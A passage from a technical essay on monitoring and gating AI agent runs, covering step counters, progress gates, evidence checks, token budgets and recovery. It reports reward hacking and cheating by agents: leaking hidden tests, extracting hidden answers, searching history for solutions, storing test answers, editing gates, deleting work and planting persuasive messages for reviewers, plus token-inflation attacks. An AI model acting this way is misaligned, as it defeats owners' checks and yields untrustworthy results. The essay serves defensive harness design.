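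Fifteen years later, Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, examined monitors that watch a program's steps and halt it when it is about to break a rule. He proved that they can enforce only safety properties, because a monitor can't use information about the future. It must decide after a finite number of steps, and when it rejects those steps it also rejects every way the run might have continued.

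Such a monitor therefore cannot enforce the requirement that the task will finish. After 500 fruitless steps, the agent might still succeed on step 501, so the monitor can never identify a violation. Halting the run wouldn't help, because the task would then not finish.

"The agent takes no more than *N* steps in a row without verified progress" is a safety property, and a monitor can enforce it with one counter that starts at zero:

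1. Before each step, halt the run if the counter has reached *N*.
2. Otherwise, let the agent take the step, then run the progress check.
3. Set the counter to zero if the check confirms progress, and add one if it doesn't.

The rule is enforceable because it counts steps rather than time. Schneider gives the example of a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. This is a safety property, but a monitor can't enforce it because time keeps passing after the program is halted. If the rule limited execution steps instead, halting the program would prevent the violation. Similarly, a harness can't guarantee its owner that the agent will make verified progress every hour, but it can guarantee that the agent will take no more than ten steps in a row without any.

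The guarantee also holds only if the monitor receives every step the rule covers, the monitor can stop the run, and the agent cannot change the monitor's record. A helper agent whose steps bypass the counter would break the first condition, and an agent with permission to edit the harness's files could break the third.

If verified progress can occur at most *K* times, a run under this rule lasts at most (*K* + 1)*N* steps. With twenty tests and *N* = 10, the limit is 200 instead of 210, because the twentieth success completes the job. The limit depends on how the check defines progress. In the cycle through the seventh, twelfth and third tests, a check that accepts any newly passing test would reset the counter at every fix, and the run could go on forever. A check that requires fewer failing tests than at any earlier point can reset the counter only twenty times. The question about departing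 customers has no known *K*. An agent could produce a new, genuine finding every ten steps indefinitely, so only a limit on the whole run would be sure to end it.

Tests of a recent monitor for agents illustrate that an agent can be guaranteed to follow safety rules and still be far from finishing its task. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Agent-C, which checks each tool call against rules about the sequence of calls before it runs. For example, a customer-service agent must identify a customer before it opens an order. If a call would break a rule, the model has to generate another, up to a retry limit. On simulated retail and airline tasks, compliance rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5.

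The perfect scores are less surprising than they look, because Agent-C blocks whatever its rules forbid. With Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, the agent completed only 53.3% of the retail tasks within the rules. That was about twice the 25.5% it completed without a monitor, so the blocking and retrying helped. But rules about the order of calls couldn't make the agent complete the other tasks.

### Cases that mislead the signals

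Some good runs look bad by the strongest signals. In the table below, distance to the goal is the measure an owner would probably think of first: failing tests, clauses found, replies received or the speed of a service.

| Case | Log growth | No repeated calls | Changed files | Passed subtasks | Distance to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refactoring that breaks tests before it mends them | Progress | Progress | Progress | Setback | Setback |
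| Search that correctly finds nothing | Progress | Progress | None | None | None |
| Wait for an outside reply | None if the agent sleeps | None if the agent keeps checking | None | None | None |
| Research that eliminates a hypothesis | Progress | Progress | None | None | None |

The weak signals give the better result in three of the four cases, but they would give the same result for many runaway runs. The cases are therefore a reason to choose a measure of progress that suits the kind of work, not to prefer weak signals.

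A refactoring reorganises code without changing what it does. In this one, the agent changes how the date function takes its input, and thirty other places in the project call that function. Most of the tests fail until the agent has updated all thirty calls. If each update takes a step, a rule that stops the run after ten steps without a drop in the number of failing tests will end it a third of the way through, with the project in worse condition than at the start.

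The owner could raise *N* to 40, but then every stuck run could waste up to 40 steps. A better measure for this phase is the number of outdated calls, which falls from thirty to zero. The harness can count them by searching the code. As with the program that returns 91, the most visible measure gets worse while the work advances. The agent should have to declare the refactoring before starting it, because otherwise it could use refactoring to excuse any rise in failing tests.

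Progress in a search that finds nothing is easy to measure if the material is finite. Suppose a lawyer asks whether any of 400 contracts contains a certain clause, and none does. The number of clauses found stays at zero, but the number of unopened contracts falls from 400 to zero, which the harness can confirm from its own records. Opening a file doesn't prove that the agent read it properly, so the lawyer could add a few contracts known to contain the clause and see whether the agent finds them. The open web has no complete list of pages to check, so a thorough search that finds nothing is very hard to tell apart from a poor one, and the owner has to decide in advance how much searching is enough.

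Nearly every progress signal fails while an agent waits, because the agent has nothing useful to do. In the computing-credits case in the previous section, an official extension would have taken 72 hours. If the agent sleeps during such a wait, ProgressWatch reports a stall after two minutes. If it checks its inbox every minute, it makes 4,320 identical calls and looks like a runaway. The harness can avoid both mistakes by treating a wait as a separate state. It suspends the run, records what the agent is waiting for and until when, and resumes when the reply arrives or the deadline passes. A suspended run takes no steps, so the count of steps without progress does not increase.

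When an agent rules out a hypothesis, it makes progress only in what it knows. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that help run networks and cloud services, gives the example of a service that slows down after a routine software update. The agent should make a few queries that distinguish between possible causes before it proposes a remedy. If there are eight equally likely causes and each query rules out half of those that remain, three queries identify the cause. Meanwhile, the service is as slow as before and no file has changed.

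The number of surviving hypotheses could measure the distance to the goal, but it is less reliable than a count of contracts. The true cause may not be among the eight, and a good query may suggest three more. A query also tests a hypothesis only if its result would have been different had the hypothesis been true. An agent that writes its own list could pad it with improbable causes and rule them out one at a time, so the harness should record each hypothesis, and the result that would eliminate it, before the agent runs the query.

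## Progress gates and how reliable their checks are

A progress signal affects a run only if the harness acts on it, and a gate is where it does so. Suppose the programmer splits the job with twenty failing tests into four parts of five tests each and puts a gate after each part. The gate works like this:

1. Before the run, the programmer fixes a completion condition for the part: its five tests pass, and no test that passed earlier now fails.
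2. When the agent reports that the part is finished, the harness collects evidence by running the tests itself.
3. The harness labels the results with a fingerprint of the project's files, so that they count only for that version of the work.
4. It compares the results with the condition.
5. It lets the agent continue, sends it back to repair the work, or stops the run.

The agent's report only triggers the check and has no effect on the result.

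### The condition and the evidence for it

A program can check a condition only if somebody has reduced it to something computable. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a catalogue of 69 small agent jobs in law, finance, medicine and software, each with its own gate. One gate tests whether a business objective is measurable by looking for a numeric target, a unit and a deadline. Another tests whether prose is readable by checking that sentences average no more than 25 words. The researchers admit that sentence length is only a proxy, and a page of short nonsense sentences would pass.

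A condition often contains several claims, and each needs its own evidence. In *Loop Engineering* (2026), an evidence record has six fields: the claim, the item it concerns, the item's version, the verifier, the result and the time. The paper recommends reading evidence from a system other than the one that took the action. For instance, if an agent asks a service to install new software, the harness should check the version on the running machine, because the installation can fail even after the service accepts the request.

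*Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) calls evidence *hard* if accepting it doesn't require trusting what the model wrote, and *soft* otherwise. A fresh run of the test suite is hard evidence, while the agent's explanation of why the tests ought to pass is soft, however detailed. When evidence is missing, the harness can tell the agent what to supply. In *ElephantBroker* (2026), for example, it might report that step 3 of a procedure still needs a deployment receipt, and it can block further progress until the agent provides one.

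### Evidence about the wrong version

Suppose all five tests pass, and the agent then tidies the date function and breaks one of them. Its statement that the tests passed is true, but it concerns a version that no longer exists. To catch this, the harness stores the files' fingerprint, or *hash*, with the test results. *Loop Engineering* gives this rule for closing a task *G*, where *H*(*G*) is the current version:

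close(*G*) ⇒ for every required claim *q* there is a record *e* with *e*.claim = *q*, *e*.version = *H*(*G*) and *e*.result = pass

After the tidying, the stored version no longer matches *H*(*G*), so the harness has to run the tests again.

A matching version doesn't show that the tests are good. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) measures success partly by whether tests that the agent didn't write pass on the real project files. By the paper's own account, passing those tests doesn't establish that they would expose the defect the agent was supposed to fix.

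### The verdict and what follows it

Bhardwaj and colleagues call a gate independent if it is separate from the agent, reads the work but not the agent's account of it, and has code the agent can't write to. They cite a harness without such a gate, which DeepSeek published in August 2026. Its documentation describes completion as "worker self-declaration" and leaves an independent evaluator for later. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) lists four other recent systems that run checks before an agent may finish.

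In *Bounded Loops*, a gate can return three verdicts. A pass lets the run continue. A rejection means the work doesn't meet the condition, and the agent tries again until it runs out of attempts. *Incapacity* means the gate couldn't assess the work, so somebody needs to repair the harness. If the agent hands in an empty or unreadable file, the gate should reject it, because producing the file was the agent's job. Bhardwaj and colleagues found 24 checks that returned incapacity in such cases. When they tested the gates on 233 altered pieces of work, 84 came back as incapacity and weren't counted in the error rate, which therefore looked perfect.

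If the fourth part of a job fails because of a mistake in the first, the harness can make a repair by reopening the first part and granting new attempts. Two parts could then keep reopening each other forever, so the owner needs to cap the number of repairs for the whole run. With at most *R* repairs and *m*ᵥ attempts for part *v*, the run makes at most (*R* + 1) × Σ*m*ᵥ attempts. For example, a run with four parts, three attempts for each part and two repairs can take up to 36 attempts.

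Sometimes the evidence is too weak to accept or reject the work. *TRACE* (2026) treats the decision as a *sequential test*, in which the gate can also wait for more evidence. The owner sets tolerable rates of false passes (α) and false stops (β). The gate accepts the work once the evidence is (1 − β)/α times as likely for good work as for bad, and rejects it once that ratio falls to β/(1 − α). With α at 1% and β at 10%, these thresholds are 90 to 1 and about 1 to 10. If each piece of evidence is independent, no rule with the same error rates needs less evidence on average. Running the same tests on the same files again adds almost nothing, so the gate shouldn't count the result as new evidence.

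### Checks by a program

A program that checks work is fast and consistent, but it will consistently miss anything its author overlooked. Bhardwaj and colleagues looked for such gaps by deliberately damaging work that a gate had accepted and running the gate again. They recorded 47 defects in gates that had passed review and shipped. In 34 of these the gate accepted bad work, in 11 it reported that it could not check the work when it should have rejected it, and in two it rejected good work.

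Some gates passed bad work because their checks found nothing to examine. One that required account books to balance accepted an empty ledger, so an agent could have passed on its first attempt by deleting the books. Another required seven headings in an operating manual and accepted a manual with no text under them. A gate meant to catch invented legal citations built its search pattern from a list of real ones, so it never checked an invented case if the list had no citations from the same series of law reports.

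The researchers repaired the gates and tested them again.

| Damaged work | Accepted by the gates | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical damage of the kinds used to find the defects | 0 of 171 | up to 2.2% |
| Evasions written by five AI agents | 0 of 38 | up to 9.2% |
| A new kind of damage, with no further repairs allowed | 14 of 60 (23.3%) | 14.4% to 35.4% |

The zeros mean only that the gates now catch the kinds of damage used to guide their repair. The new kind of damage removed the content of the work but kept its structure. For example, a data-processing agreement was left with clause headings but no clauses. The 23.3% applies only to these gates and this damage, and the rate for ordinary mistakes could be very different. Still, a gate that has caught every known error will probably miss some unfamiliar ones.

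Tests cover only the cases that someone thought to include. *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests* argues that adding more tests can't close this gap, and recommends formal proofs, which can cover every input. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write security software under the control of GNATprove, a program that checks such proofs. GNATprove confirmed 49,280 statements about the code, and the paper estimates that supervision cost 20 to 40 times less than comparable proofs by hand. For most of the software, however, the proofs ruled out only runtime errors, such as division by zero. They showed that selected components do what they should. Some defects went undetected even with the prover.

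### Checks by a second model

A second model can assess qualities that nobody has reduced to a rule, such as whether a repair is needlessly complicated, but it can also be wrong in ways that are hard to predict. *LoopSkill* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points to known biases in model judges, which tend to prefer longer answers and answers they wrote themselves, and whose verdicts can depend on the order of the options.

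Bhardwaj and colleagues prove a simple result about adding a model to a programmed check. If the harness requires both to pass the work, then

α(both) ≤ α(program) and β(both) ≥ β(program)

where α is the share of bad work that passes and β is the share of good work that the gate rejects. Bad work can pass both checks only if it passes the program, so false passes can't increase, however poor the model is. An agent that hides a persuasive message to the reviewer in its work gains nothing against the program. The cost is that the model may reject good work. If the harness accepts a pass from either check, the inequalities reverse, and the model gives bad work a way round the program.

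The proof doesn't show how much a reviewer helps, which depends partly on the reviewer's instructions. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a set of methods for economic theory, has a separate model try to find flaws in each proof instead of asking it whether the proof looks right. It also orders its gates from quickest to slowest, so no time is spent running later gates on a claim that has failed an early one.

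### Checks by a person

People can notice when the completion condition is wrong. If one of the twenty tests expects the wrong weekday, a program that runs the tests will reject every correct repair, but a programmer can find the error by checking a calendar. However, people are slow and often approve things without examining them. They also tend to check a machine less carefully over time when it is nearly always right, which psychologists call *automation complacency*.

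How often this happens with agents is uncertain. In their survey of agents for networks and cloud services, Bilal and colleagues classify research on people and automation as evidence transferred from other fields, separate from direct tests of such agents. But simple arithmetic suggests why the problem would arise. Suppose an agent asks for 100 approvals a day and two are harmful. A person who approves everything is right 98 times, and the log shows 100 human approvals, but the false-pass rate is 100% because both harmful requests were approved.

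An owner can measure this by planting a few requests that ought to fail, as the lawyer in the previous section did with contracts containing a known clause. Fewer requests would probably help too. Bilal and colleagues base the required gates on the agent's authority, so an agent that only reads data faces fewer gates than one that changes live systems. Reviewers can then focus on the changes.

An approval request also has to block the actions that depend on it. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six widely used open-source frameworks and found that none reliably prevented actions while a run was paused, cancelled or timed out. A recurring fault was that an approval request paused its own branch while a parallel branch kept running, so even a careful reviewer could reject an action after the rest of the run had continued.

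### The Proof-or-Stop experiment

In *Proof-or-Stop* (July 2026), Huang, Hsia and colleagues tested what happens when a review is binding. Their system treats "reviewed", "tested" and "done" as claims by the agent. It changes the status of the work only if the evidence is fresh, matches the current source files and can be verified mechanically. According to the project page, an agent without such evidence has to repair the work, accept a lower status or stop.

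The system uses "proof" to mean evidence that the gate accepts under stated assumptions about what to trust, not a guarantee that the program is correct. It signs its receipts with a key kept on the local machine, so somebody who controlled both the machine and the key could presumably sign a false receipt. In tests, the system rejected all 18 kinds of tampering that the researchers tried, and its unsupervised loop passed all ten test scenarios without declaring unfinished work done.

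The main experiment was an *ablation*, which removes parts of a system to see what each contributes. It had 9,240 trials on 24 programming tasks. The researchers counted how often each version delivered work that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones.

| Version | Passed visible tests, failed hidden ones | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Plain loop with a compute budget | 31 of 1,800 | 1.7% |
| Loop with a reviewer whose verdict did not bind | 14 of 1,800 | 0.8% |
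| Loop with a gate | 2 of 1,800 | 0.1% |

Huang and colleagues preregistered the comparison between the plain loop and the gate, which showed a difference of 1.6 percentage points (95% interval 0.8 to 2.5). The comparison between the gate and the non-binding reviewer is more useful to someone designing a harness, because both versions used nearly the same number of tokens. There were 31 bad deliveries with the plain loop, 14 with the reviewer, and 2 when the reviewer's verdict was binding. If a harness already runs reviews, making them binding may take few extra tokens.

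The experiment used only one model family. Its 1,800 trials covered 24 tasks, or 75 per task if they were spread evenly. Repeated attempts at one task often fail for the same reason, so the trials provide less independent evidence than their total implies. The paper is a preprint by the tool's developers, and in August 2026 their project page still listed the code as awaiting public release. The counts also cover only false passes, not correct work that was rejected, so a gate that let nothing through would have scored zero.

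Huang and colleagues also used the system on their own software. Reviews of 565 pieces of work produced 1,007 findings, and the developers resolved 94.8% of them. In a subset the project page calls the deep set, 93% of the findings came from independent review while the author's own tests were passing. This supports using review as well as tests, although the system's builders again reported the results themselves.

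### What a strict gate can cost

LoopSkill is a gate system much like Proof-or-Stop, but its results were far worse. It ties every report to the current task, files, reviewer and state of the run, and rejects any report that doesn't match. Zhao, Liu and colleagues compared it with simpler setups on 20 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark described earlier, with 30 minutes for each attempt. A separate process then tested the patches, or code changes, whether or not LoopSkill had approved them.

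| Arrangement | Correct patches |
|---|---|
| Ordinary coding agent | 14 of 20 |
| Agent and reviewer | 11 of 19 |
| Agent and reviewer under LoopSkill | 7 of 19 |

None of LoopSkill's 19 scored runs reached final approval, so all seven of its correct patches ended as false stops. Eight runs failed because a report didn't match the required format or the recorded version of the files. Six failed at the start over identifiers or set-up requests, three failed while recovering from lost messages, and two failed because they breached procedure or policy. In several cases the agent had finished a patch but described it with the wrong hash or field. The researchers conclude that the harness should fill in these details itself instead of relying on a model to copy them.

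The study is too weak to show that strict gates lower success in general. The researchers planned 140 trials but cut the study to 60 after seeing interim results, so they treat it as exploratory. On the 18 tasks with valid results for both LoopSkill and the reviewer arrangement, outcomes differed on four, and the reviewer arrangement solved all four (*p* = 0.125). The 30-minute limit also hurt the arrangement with the most procedure. Even so, the result shows why anyone building a gate has to measure false stops as well as false passes. Zhao, Liu and colleagues note that they can't calculate a false-pass rate from their data, because they have no count of the invalid reports that LoopSkill should have rejected.

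### How far apart to put the gates

Spacing gates farther apart reduces the resources used for checking but lets the agent do more work on top of mistakes. Suppose each step has a 0.02 probability of spoiling the work, a check uses as many resources as five steps, and the harness runs a check after every *k* steps. If the check finds a mistake, the harness restores the last saved state and the agent repeats all *k* steps.

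A block is good with probability 0.98^*k*, so it takes 1/0.98^*k* attempts on average. Each attempt costs *k* + 5 steps and, if it succeeds, produces *k* useful ones. The cost per useful step is therefore

(1 + 5/*k*) / 0.98^*k*

| Steps between gates | Cost per useful step |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1 |
| 5 | 2.2 |
| 13 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 1.9 |
| 50 | 3.0 |

The total work per useful step is lowest with a gate every 13 steps. With a gate after every step, checking takes five times as much work as the steps themselves, while with a gate every 50 steps, nearly two thirds of the blocks contain a mistake. The owner doesn't need a precise estimate of the error rate, since any spacing between 9 and 20 steps keeps the total within about 4% of the minimum. Checks that take more work should be less frequent. If a check takes as much work as 20 steps, as a person's review easily could, the best spacing is 23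 steps and the total rises to about 3.0 steps of work per useful step.

The calculations so far assume a perfect check. Suppose instead that it passes 10% of bad blocks. With 13 steps between gates, 23% of attempts are bad. Out of 100 attempts, the gate accepts 77 good blocks and about 2.3 bad ones, so about 2.9% of accepted blocks are bad. A task of ten blocks then has about a 26% chance of containing at least one bad block (1 − 0.971¹⁰). If the check passed 23.3% of bad blocks, as the repaired gates in *Bounded Loops* did with unfamiliar damage, that chance would be about 49%.

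Retries make this worse when a block is beyond the agent's ability. If every attempt is bad and the gate has a 10% chance of passing each one, it has a 65% chance of passing at least one in ten attempts. A cap on attempts therefore prevents some false passes as well as saving money.

The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and equally likely at every step, that a check never rejects good work, and that every step costs the same. In practice, mistakes cluster on hard steps, an agent may repeat the same mistake on every attempt, and later steps cost more. A programmed check also always gives the same verdict on the same work, so retries are a risk only if the attempts differ. The formula is best used to choose a rough interval between gates, and the owner can then move each gate to the nearest natural boundary. For example, a gate in the middle of the refactoring in the previous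 section would have rejected good work.

### Agents that satisfy the check instead of the task

The calculation also assumes that mistakes are accidental. The main objection to progress gates is that an agent may learn to satisfy the check instead of doing the task, which researchers call *reward hacking*. Bad work would then tend to be the kind the gate can't detect, so a false-pass rate measured on accidental mistakes would be too low.

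METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, shows how much cheating can distort a measurement. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any public model it had tested in the same harness. It defined cheating as any attempt to score better by exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task ruled out. In one task, the model put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

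| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these estimates robust. All three come from the same set of runs, and the highest is more than 20 times the lowest. An owner whose gate accepted those passes without further checks would be in the situation the last row describes. METR says the wording of the prompts and task instructions can also affect how often a model cheats.

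Agents also search for an existing solution when none is available. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave coding models 20 hard tasks from three large open-source projects, in a sandbox with no network access and no copy of the official solutions. Nearly every model tried to find a solution instead of working one out, first in the project's version history and then more widely on the machine. These attempts were rare on easy problems and usually began after an honest effort had stalled. An agent is in a similar position after a gate has rejected its work several times. However, Gui's definition of an attempt is broad and covers some searches of installed packages that an honest programmer might make.

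*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the resulting false passes on 30 programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features. Hidden tests combined those features without adding requirements beyond the specification. In a database task, for example, the visible tests checked joining, grouping and filtering separately, while a hidden test used all three in one query.

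Every frontier agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but scores on the hidden tests were often much lower. Claude Code's gap between visible and hidden scores was 43 to 48 percentage points with each of three search methods. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in code size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation between runs. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks below 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks above 25,000 lines, where at least one program passed every visible test and no hidden ones. More rounds of work did not reliably close the gap and sometimes widened it.

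SpecBench probably goes too far in treating the whole gap as reward hacking. One agent did write a 2,900-line "compiler" that stored the answers to the visible tests, but an honest agent can also build features that work separately and fail together. *Countdown-Code* (2026) makes this distinction explicitly and doesn't count a solution as reward hacking merely because it passes visible tests and fails hidden ones. A gate passes bad work in either case, but the remedies differ. Better instructions might help the honest agent but probably wouldn't stop one that stores answers.

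### Hidden and independent checks

Defenders of gates reply that the agent should not be able to see or change the check, and part of this works well. In tests, a harness by Bhardwaj and colleagues stopped agents that declared success without doing anything, edited the gate's code or changed which tests the gate would run. In SpecBench and Proof-or-Stop, hidden tests caught what the visible tests had missed.

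Protecting the gate's code doesn't stop an agent from deleting the work, another attack that Bhardwaj and colleagues tried, because the agent has to be able to change the work. The gate must therefore fail if there is nothing to check. Hidden tests can also leak, as METR's evaluation showed, so they should be kept on a machine that the agent can't reach and should never run where the agent's code could read them.

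A gate can be a separate program and still miss the same errors as the agent, especially if a similar model wrote both. Bhardwaj and colleagues say that their separation of agent and gate doesn't show that the two make different mistakes. A reviewer from another developer, or a programmed check written by a person, seems less likely to miss the same errors, but confirming this would require testing it on work known to be bad.

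Hidden checks also make repairs harder, because an agent told only that something failed has to guess what to fix. More detailed failure messages reveal a little about the hidden tests, and after enough attempts the agent may know them about as well as the visible ones. Owners can reduce this problem by using visible tests with full error messages at the regular gates and saving the hidden tests for a single check at the end. If the work fails that check and the agent gets another attempt, the owner should write new hidden tests first.

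## Combining limits, gates and recovery after a stop

Suppose the job with twenty failing tests is split into four parts with a gate after each, a part normally takes about 50,000 tokens, and the owner caps the run at 300,000. If the agent gets stuck on the first part, a cap alone lets it use all 300,000 tokens there. A gate alone keeps the agent out of the second part but doesn't limit the tokens it uses on the first. If the gate runs only when the agent reports that the part is finished, it may never run. A gate after every ten steps would run, but any one of those steps could start a hundred helpers before it did.

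The owner can combine the two by giving each part 60,000 tokens and releasing each part's tokens only when the previous part has passed its gate. A run that gets stuck on the first part stops after 60,000 tokens instead of 300,000. Four successful parts use at most 240,000, which leaves 60,000 in reserve. The reserve matters because tighter limits cause more false stops. If the third part needs 65,000 tokens, a harness that ends the run at 60,000 wastes the work on the two parts that passed.

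### Releasing tokens one subtask at a time

Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, describe a harness that works this way. They designed it to resist attacks that inflate an agent's token use, but its budgets also apply to runs that go wrong without an attacker. Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel one booking and make another. The harness handles the request as follows:

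1. Before the run, it loads a fixed graph of subtasks. Each subtask has a goal, a list of permitted tools, a list of subtasks that must come first, and a completion condition that the agent can't see.
2. Once the earlier subtasks have passed, the harness grants the next one a token budget. No subtask ever gets a second grant.
3. Every model and tool call goes through the harness, which reserves tokens before a model call and settles the account afterwards.
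4. When the agent ends the subtask, the harness compares the airline's own records with the hidden condition. If the booking really is cancelled, it issues a *certificate*, which unlocks the next subtask.
5. The harness replaces the conversation so far with a short list of facts and remaining duties.

The agent can plan freely within a subtask, but it can't add subtasks, because each would bring a new budget. Certification doesn't use a model, so a tool result containing the word "completed" has no effect on it. Each certificate is tied to one run, one subtask and the version of the records that the harness checked, so it can't be reused in another run.

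A certificate stays valid even if the records later change for legitimate reasons. This is looser than the rule in *Loop Engineering*, where evidence about an old version no longer counts. A later subtask could undo an earlier one while both keep their certificates, so Chen and colleagues separately check the final state to judge the whole task.

### Calibrating the budget on normal runs

To set the grants, Chen and colleagues recorded runs without attacks and calculated how much credit each completed subtask would have needed. If call *j* used *c*ⱼ tokens and the harness had to reserve *q*ⱼ for it, the credit needed is the largest value, over all the calls, of

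*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ⱼ₋₁ + *q*ⱼ

In the earlier example of three calls, this comes to 48,000 tokens, although the calls used only 45,000.

The researchers then set a baseline at the 95th percentile of the token requirements for the most demanding subtask in each training task. Because a baseline fitted to one set of tasks may be too low for others, they divided the tasks into five groups, computed a baseline from four groups at a time, and recorded how far each task in the fifth group was above or below it. They sorted these differences from lowest to highest and added one near the top to the original baseline. In the retail part of their test, which had 60 training tasks, this was the 58th difference. If the baseline is 50,000 tokens and that difference is 6,000, the reference figure is 56,000, and a 2% margin raises the grant to 57,120. If the subtask's first call alone requires a larger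 reservation, the harness bases the grant on that reservation instead.

This method sets one reference figure for each combination of model and line of business. A booking lookup therefore gets about as many tokens as the hardest subtask, and an agent that gets stuck on the lookup can waste most of them.

Calibration also needs many normal runs, nearly all of them successful. A training task with an unverified subtask counts as an infinite difference, so three such tasks out of 60 would leave no usable figure. The same formula requires at least 19 training tasks. One of the five areas in the test had only three, and Chen and colleagues don't explain how they calibrated the budget for that area.

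### A recovery pool that never refills

When a subtask runs out of tokens, the harness freezes it and may resume it from a separate *recovery pool*, which held 10% of the run's total cap in the tests. With a cap of 300,000 tokens, the pool would hold 30,000 and ordinary grants would come from the other 270,000. All interrupted subtasks share the pool, and the whole run gets at most three recovery attempts. Successful attempts and restarts don't refill the pool. If recovery drew on the ordinary tokens, an attacker could cause repeated interruptions and get a new budget each time.

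Three events can lead to recovery: an exhausted budget, a suspicious pattern, such as identical calls that change nothing in the records, and a temporary fault, such as a timeout. Before attempting recovery, the harness accounts for any calls still in progress and checks which of the agent's actions took effect. It keeps the completed actions and allows a retry only of those it has confirmed did not happen. The agent then starts a fresh conversation built from verified facts, without any content the harness withheld as suspect.

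### Results on customer-service tasks

Chen and colleagues tested the harness on τ²-bench, in which agents deal with simulated customers and change simulated business records. They used 127 test tasks and two lightweight models, Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The baseline agent received the same graph of subtasks and the same caps of 100 steps and 35 minutes, but no certificates, token budgets or recovery pool.

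Without an attack, the controls had little effect on overall task completion or token use. The controlled agent and the baseline both completed 76% of tasks with Qwen. With DeepSeek, the controlled agent completed 86% and the baseline 83%, a difference of about four tasks. The controlled agent's total token use stayed within 1.5% of the baseline's for both models.

The table shows Qwen's results under the strongest version of each attack.

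| Attack | Tokens per task, baseline | Tokens per task, with controls | Reduction | Success with controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 KiB of filler in one tool result | 912,800 | about 211,000 | 76.9% | 3 points below baseline |
| Four 128 KiB messages that stay in the history | 274,700 | 212,800 | 22.5% | 43%, against 57% |
| Four false timeout errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | 5.1% | 48%, against 43% |

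The reduction depends largely on how much waste the attack causes. An unprotected agent rereads the filler at every later call, but four false errors cause only a few extra calls. They raised the baseline's use from 179,400 tokens to 218,300, so the harness had little to save.

Under the heaviest history attack, the agent with controls used fewer tokens but also completed fewer tasks. It used about 495,000 tokens per completed task (tokens divided by success rate), compared with about 482,000 for the baseline. An owner who needs a predictable bill might still prefer the controls. Results with DeepSeek were similar. The controls cut token use by about 74% for the largest tool outputs, but success was lower under the strongest history and error attacks.

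The comparison favours the new harness because the baseline had no token budget. A plain cap of 300,000 tokens per run would also have prevented an average use of 912,800, and the experiment can't show how much the full design improves on such a cap. Larger models might also detect the filler, or recover from the errors using fewer tokens.

The success rates could also miss some of the damage that recovery causes. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) reports an earlier experiment which found that τ²-bench's scorer accepts work in which the agent issued the same refund twice. An agent that resumes after an interruption is especially likely to make that kind of mistake.

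### What a bare cutoff costs

Chen and colleagues also ran the harness without its recovery pool, so interrupted subtasks did not resume. These figures, again for Qwen, are averages across all four strengths of each attack.

| Attack | Success with recovery | Success without recovery | Interrupted subtasks that recovery completed | Share of the pool used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages that stay in the history | 58% | 21% | 77% | 39% |
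| Oversized tool results | 64% | 23% | 81% | 19% |
| False errors | 55% | 31% | 59% | 32% |

Removing recovery lowered the success rate by 24 to 41 percentage points, eliminating nearly two thirds of the successes under the first two attacks and over two fifths under the third. Even under the history attack, recovery used only about 4% of the total allowance (39% of a pool that held 10% of the cap).

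A cutoff without recovery also did worse than having no token budget. The baseline completed 57% of tasks under the strongest history attack, while the harness without recovery averaged 21% across all strengths of that attack. Most of the runs that the cutoff ended would probably have succeeded with more tokens. The loss would be smaller with looser budgets or without an attacker, since these budgets were close to normal use and the attacks pushed runs past them. But an owner who sets tight limits for each part of a job will probably need a way to continue after a stop.

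The full design suits work that a company does many times and records in a database. Somebody has to write the graph and the completion conditions in advance, and the harness needs reliable records. Airline bookings meet these requirements, but the earlier question about why customers are leaving does not, because nobody could write its hidden condition before knowing the answer. For a one-off job, an owner could still split the work into a few parts, cap each one and keep a small reserve.

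### Half-finished changes

A limit can stop a run between two actions that belong together. The airline's agent may have cancelled the old flight without booking the new one, which leaves the customer worse off than before the run. Restoring a saved state doesn't reverse the cancellation. The UK AISI lists external side effects among the things its saved states leave out, and Zhang gives the same warning about Agent libOS.

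Trofimov and Novikov measured what agents do in this situation, using recorded runs from AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps. Agents in AppWorld write blocks of code that make several changes. If a block fails partway, the earlier changes remain, but the agent sees only an error and usually rewrites the block. The researchers drew a random sample of 200 from 1,917 candidate failures and used the app databases to confirm partial changes in 145. They could judge what happened next in 143 of these cases, and in 30 the agent did harm as it continued. Weighted to represent all the candidates, the estimated rate of harm is 24.6% (95% interval 15.6 to 34.4).

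Twenty of the 30 harmful continuations repeated an effect. Four destroyed something, for example by emptying a shopping cart that the user had filled before the run. Six made a wrong new change, such as ordering a product nobody had asked for. In all 30, the damage remained at the end of the run.

Ordinary coding errors, not resource limits, caused these failures, but a hard stop in the middle of a block would leave the same kind of partial state. Nearly all the confirmed cases came from one shopping app, and many involved older models such as GPT-4 Turbo. Some of the wrong orders may have been planning mistakes that would have happened anyway.

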